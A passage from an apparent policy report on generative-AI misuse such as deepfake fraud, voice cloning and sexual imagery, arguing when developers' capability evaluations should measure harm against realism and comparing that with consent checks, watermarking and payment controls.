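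*Generative Propaganda* (2025) contrasts research that predicts misuse from what the tools can do with research that records misuse as it happens. Records correct mistaken predictions, but they are available only after misuse has begun, and some trackers count harmless and consensual uses along with malicious ones.

Defenders also respond to warnings. If employers read the payroll forecast and start ringing managers back, the fraud may never become profitable, and the forecast will look wrong even though the cloning improved as predicted. A forecaster can reduce this problem by making separate predictions for the fidelity of the fakes, how often they are accepted under current checks, and the actual losses, so that others can see which prediction failed. But defences may work less well in practice than in tests. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) notes that detectors trained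 on clean audio lose accuracy on audio sent over phone networks and messaging apps.

People in a laboratory have less to lose than victims but may pay closer attention than a busy clerk, so the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Lavan told Scientific American that credibility ratings are informative, but that real hiring decisions involve higher stakes and more competing considerations. People can also believe a fake without complying. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) points out that describing an attack's realism, targeting and automation does not explain why a victim complies. A clerk may be certain she is talking to her manager and still insist on the form, so the test should record whether she changes the account.

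Detection accuracy eventually stops being useful for forecasting. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* cites a review that puts people's average accuracy at detecting deepfakes at about 55.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Once listeners are guessing, their accuracy stays the same even as voice clones improve. But harm can still grow as clones start to fool close relatives, remain convincing through longer calls or need shorter voice samples. Forecasters would have to switch to harder tests before accuracy reaches 50%, for example by testing family members instead of strangers or using ten-minute conversations instead of single sentences.

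## Should capability evaluations track harm against realism?

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, to inform decisions about its release and safeguards. Developers should probably track harm against realism in these evaluations for a few kinds of misuse, mainly impersonation, fake evidence and attacks on identity checks. A single realism score for every new model would be much less useful, and for sexual imagery other measures would do more good.

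The case for tracking it has four premises:

1. Some harms rise steeply once fakes reach a certain level of fidelity.
2. Developers can measure that fidelity before they release a model.
3. The result can change what they decide.
4. The harm prevented is worth more than the test costs.

### Do the premises hold?

The evidence for a steep rise is mostly indirect. The profit model predicts one, and the counts of AI abuse videos are consistent with one, but nobody has plotted the harm from a real misuse against measured fidelity. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that image generators "crossed a threshold" in 2022, after which sexual deepfakes surged. Their history also shows that realism was not enough on its own. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion both made near-photographic pictures that year. OpenAI kept its model on its own servers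 behind filters, and the researchers know of no large-scale use of it for sexual images of particular people. Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, and users could easily switch off its filter. For most victims, the important improvement was in likeness. Early victims were mostly celebrities, until a tool called DreamBooth let users teach the model a private person's face from three to five photographs.

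Fidelity is fairly easy to measure by testing whether strangers can spot a fake. HYPE's untimed test cost about $60 per model in 2019. Finding out whether a bank clerk or a sister would accept the fake is harder and more expensive. Developers can't skip testing by assuming the newest model is the most convincing, because *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reports that faces from more advanced generators were not necessarily harder for people to detect.

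Test results have influenced at least one release. OpenAI became more willing to publish the largest GPT-2 after tests found a small gain in credibility. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google added an image generator to Google Earth in July 2026 and withdrew it within a day, after misleading reconstructions spread. Google already offered the generator elsewhere, but this time it was in a mapping tool that people trust to show real places. Testing the images inside the map might have revealed the problem even if testing them on a blank page did not.

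Whether the benefit exceeds the cost depends on three quantities that nobody knows well. A test is worth running if

q × m × L > C

where q is the chance that the result changes a decision, L is the loss from the misuse that the changed decision would block, m is the share of that loss that does not simply move to another tool, and C is the cost. Suppose a test costs $200,000, has a 5% chance of changing a decision, and 80% of the blocked fraudsters would switch to a rival model. The loss at stake then has to exceed $20 million. Arup alone lost about $25 million, so the test could pay for itself. But if every fraudster can switch, m is zero and no test is worth its price.

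### What the evaluation would contain

Wu and colleagues recommend testing realism, legible text, consistent faces and low cost together, in the context of the decision the fake is meant to influence. In refund fraud, for example, the decision is whether to grant a refund to a customer who photographed an undamaged phone and had a model add a cracked screen.

The checkers should be claims handlers from several retailers, working at their usual speed. They should agree months earlier to unannounced tests, so that they aren't looking for fakes during the test. Their queue should also include control photographs of phones that really are cracked, to show how often the handlers reject honest claims.

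The researchers need fakes from several versions of the developer's model and from the best rival model. A fraudster can keep editing a picture until it looks right, so the people making the fakes should get a fixed amount of time and unlimited rounds of editing within it. Wu and colleagues also want developers to test cheap and high-volume versions as thoroughly as the flagship, because low prices make repeated attempts affordable.

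Suppose the handlers decide 300 claims of each kind. The results in the table are invented.

| Source of the photograph | Claims paid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real damage | 85% | 81–89% |
| Developer's model from two years ago | 12% | 9–16% |
| Developer's current model | 24% | 20–29% |
| Best rival model | 46% | 40–52% |
| New model, safeguards off | 51% | 45–57% |
| New model, safeguards on | 49% | 43–55% |

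These intervals treat every claim as independent. If each handler decides many claims, the true intervals are wider.

The new model's fakes succeed about twice as often as the current model's, and the safeguards make almost no difference. Counting refused requests would not reveal this problem.

The developer should decide what to do about each possible result before seeing any of them, since the pressure to release will be greatest once the model is finished. Suppose fraudsters break even when retailers pay 30% of fake claims. The plan might be:

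- If the new model's whole interval is below 30%, release it normally.
- If the interval includes 30%, test more claims.
- If the whole interval is above 30% and the model clearly beats the best rival, hold back photo editing for three months while retailers change their checks.
- If the whole interval is above 30% but the model doesn't clearly beat the rival, release it and warn retailers.

With these invented results, the developer would release the model with a warning. The new model leads the rival by five percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference is −3 to 13. The developer would have to repeat the test after any major change. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this after changes such as those to training data, architecture or the way a model is released.

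### When rivals already offer the same quality

The most common objection is that holding back one model achieves nothing if criminals can use another. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. An analyst has to describe the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that the model adds to the risk, how easily people could defend against the added risk, and the assumptions behind the analysis. When the researchers applied these steps to seven published analyses of misuse, only one, on child sexual abuse material, covered them all. A 2019 analysis of voice-cloning scams fell short partly because it made few direct comparisons with closed models or other technology.

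In their own assessments, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little risk at the time in automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools. They found considerable added risk for fake intimate images. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but an open model adapted to one person's face made the job much easier for non-experts, and the model's developer could not enforce any limits. So the same objection can hold for one misuse but not another. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with existing alternatives.

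Comparing each model only with its rivals has a serious flaw. If every developer matches the others and then goes slightly further, each release looks harmless while the increases add up. In the refund example, the new model adds at most a few points to what the rival already offers, yet the success rate of fakes made with the developer's own models has risen from 12% to 51% in two years. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares this gradual increase to boiling a frog. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope, particularly for open-weight models.

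The remedy is to report a second comparison, against a fixed baseline. For refunds, this could be the share of claims paid when a forger uses ordinary photo-editing software. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, past cases and expert judgement, and then adds the models' contribution. Comparing a model with its rivals helps its developer decide whether to release it, while the fixed baseline shows banks, retailers and regulators how much the danger has grown.

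Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument altogether. Among their evidence is Stable Diffusion 2.0. Stability AI removed sexual images from its training data even though version 1 was already public. On Civitai, a site for sharing adapted models, three searches for sexual images returned 128 results for version 2 and at least 179,345 for version 1.

This comparison probably exaggerates the filter's effect. The paper's counts imply that version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual adapted models than version 1, but also about 80 times fewer harmless ones, so people avoided it for everything. The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity. More importantly, anyone who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1, so the figures don't show that abuse fell.

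Their argument about friction is more convincing. They cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find the material. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and small obstacles may well stop them. Organised fraudsters will change tools more readily because they have money at stake.

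### Other objections

More tests of whether strangers can spot a StyleGAN portrait or a short, clean voice clone would teach us little, because those fakes are already past the threshold. But fakes have not passed every check. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 17 radiologists looked at X-rays generated by ChatGPT. Before anyone mentioned fakes, 41% of the radiologists noticed that some images were AI-generated, and once they knew, they told real from generated with 75% accuracy. Tests are also still useful for finding out whether fakes can fool close relatives, whether they hold up in long calls, and whether fake documents can match other records.

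Customers want realism too, and a developer won't make its pictures worse to hinder fraudsters. Such limits can be unpopular. After users complained about version 2 of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI apparently went back to training on sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk, and a realism test doesn't either. However, a developer can respond to a bad result without reducing quality. It can delay one feature, require consent to copy a real person, or warn the businesses that will receive the fakes, none of which affects customers who want realistic pictures of landscapes.

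Deception in a laboratory is a poor proxy for harm. Bhatti and colleagues played only the first 10–15 seconds of scam calls to participants who had nothing at stake, and they note that a real scammer would adapt and increase the pressure. Wu and colleagues add that even a visibly flawed image can cause an expensive mistake if the recipient trusts the sender. Testing real staff at their normal work addresses many of these problems, because researchers record whether the claim was paid instead of whether the picture looked real. They still can't observe how many people will attempt the fraud, so a harm estimate needs a separate, much less certain estimate of that number.

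Publishing a threshold might tell criminals which model to use and whom to target. *SynthForensics* (2026), which presents a collection of generated videos for testing detectors, argues that publication helps defenders substantially and attackers very little, since attackers can already make similar videos with public tools. This argument is reasonable for models already on sale, but less reassuring for an unreleased model or a result that names the bank with the weakest check. A developer could give the details to the affected companies first and later publish acceptance rates by type of checker, leaving out company names and the prompts that worked best.

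The legal objection applies mainly to sexual material. In November 2025, the British minister Lord Hanson wrote that companies were legally blocked from testing whether an AI could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or faced significant legal risk if they did (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says ministers can now permit organisations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing. In the US, Stanford researchers have proposed a safe harbour that would let companies run such tests without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

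There is rarely a good reason to measure how realistic such images look, even where the law allows it. The harm begins well below photographic quality, so the developer needs to know whether the model can produce them at all. Showing the images to a panel of viewers would cause more harm and provide very little information.

### Where other measures do more good

The table compares realism tests with the main alternatives. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tested these measures against each other.

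| Misuse | Best use of effort | What a realism test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating an executive | Call-backs and a second approver | Warning of when live video calls become convincing |
| Calls from a cloned relative | Verified consent before cloning | A good deal, if relatives are the listeners |
| Fooling automated identity checks | Testing each new generator against the software | This is the realism test |
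| Forged receipts and damage photographs | Realism tests, and matching claims to purchase records | Early warning for shops and insurers |
| Sexual images of adults | Filtered training data, safeguards and consent checks | Very little |
| AI child abuse material | Filtered training data, safeguards, and origin marks for investigators | Very little |
| Political fakes | Tracking incidents and correcting them quickly | Some, for audio and secret recordings |
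| False reports in a crisis | Confirmation from independent sources, and origin marks | Some, if viewers have to decide quickly |

Tracking incidents is the only one of these measures that can reveal a misuse nobody predicted. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the OECD's records of incidents reported in the media up to August 2026 and finds many cases of criminal misuse and rapid growth. But media interest affects those counts, and they arrive too late to inform the release that caused the harm. They are most useful for checking earlier forecasts and choosing what to test next.

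Testing safeguards is the better choice when the output is harmful whether or not anyone believes it. For open-weight models, testers also have to train the model further, because that is how users remove the limits. Kamachee and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video generators. Only the report for Cosmos described tests for sexual content, though another developer mentioned some by email. None of the ten reports described testing the model after harmful retraining.

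Verifying consent works against misuse that copies a real person, but it won't stop a scammer who needs only a believable stranger. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), these four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only asked the user to tick a box or make a similar declaration. A fifth, Descript, required a recorded consent statement, which the testers thought was easy to get around. The companies may have tightened their checks since the test in March 2025. A spoken statement that changes every time would be harder to fake from old recordings.

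Marking the origin of media means adding a hidden watermark or a signed record of how the file was made. Wu and colleagues recount that Google's watermark detector helped expose a fake photograph of a US senator in hospital in July 2026. But a picture without a watermark may still be fake, and researchers showed a month later that they could remove watermarks from AI images. Visible labels don't solve the problem either. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, labels raised the share of AI videos that people recognised from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Chinese authorities detained someone for publishing a fake video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, despite its AI label, because the emergency was still false.

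Marks that identify images as AI-generated can't prevent the harm of child abuse images, which begins when someone makes them. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt's *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* still recommends that developers build in these marks, because they help police and moderators.

Strengthening checks is usually the best defence against payment fraud, because a good procedure keeps working as fakes improve. Wu and colleagues advise staff to confirm new payment instructions by calling an independently verified number and to get a second person's approval for exceptions. Independent verification matters because fraudsters can fake more than one channel. Those who targeted the Italian wealth manager Fideuram combined cloned voices of executives with impersonated message threads, so an employee who asked for confirmation in the same thread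 would have been asking the fraudsters. These checks slow every real payment, and a small firm may not adopt them until it has evidence that its current ones fail. A realism test on its own staff could provide that evidence before a fraud occurs.
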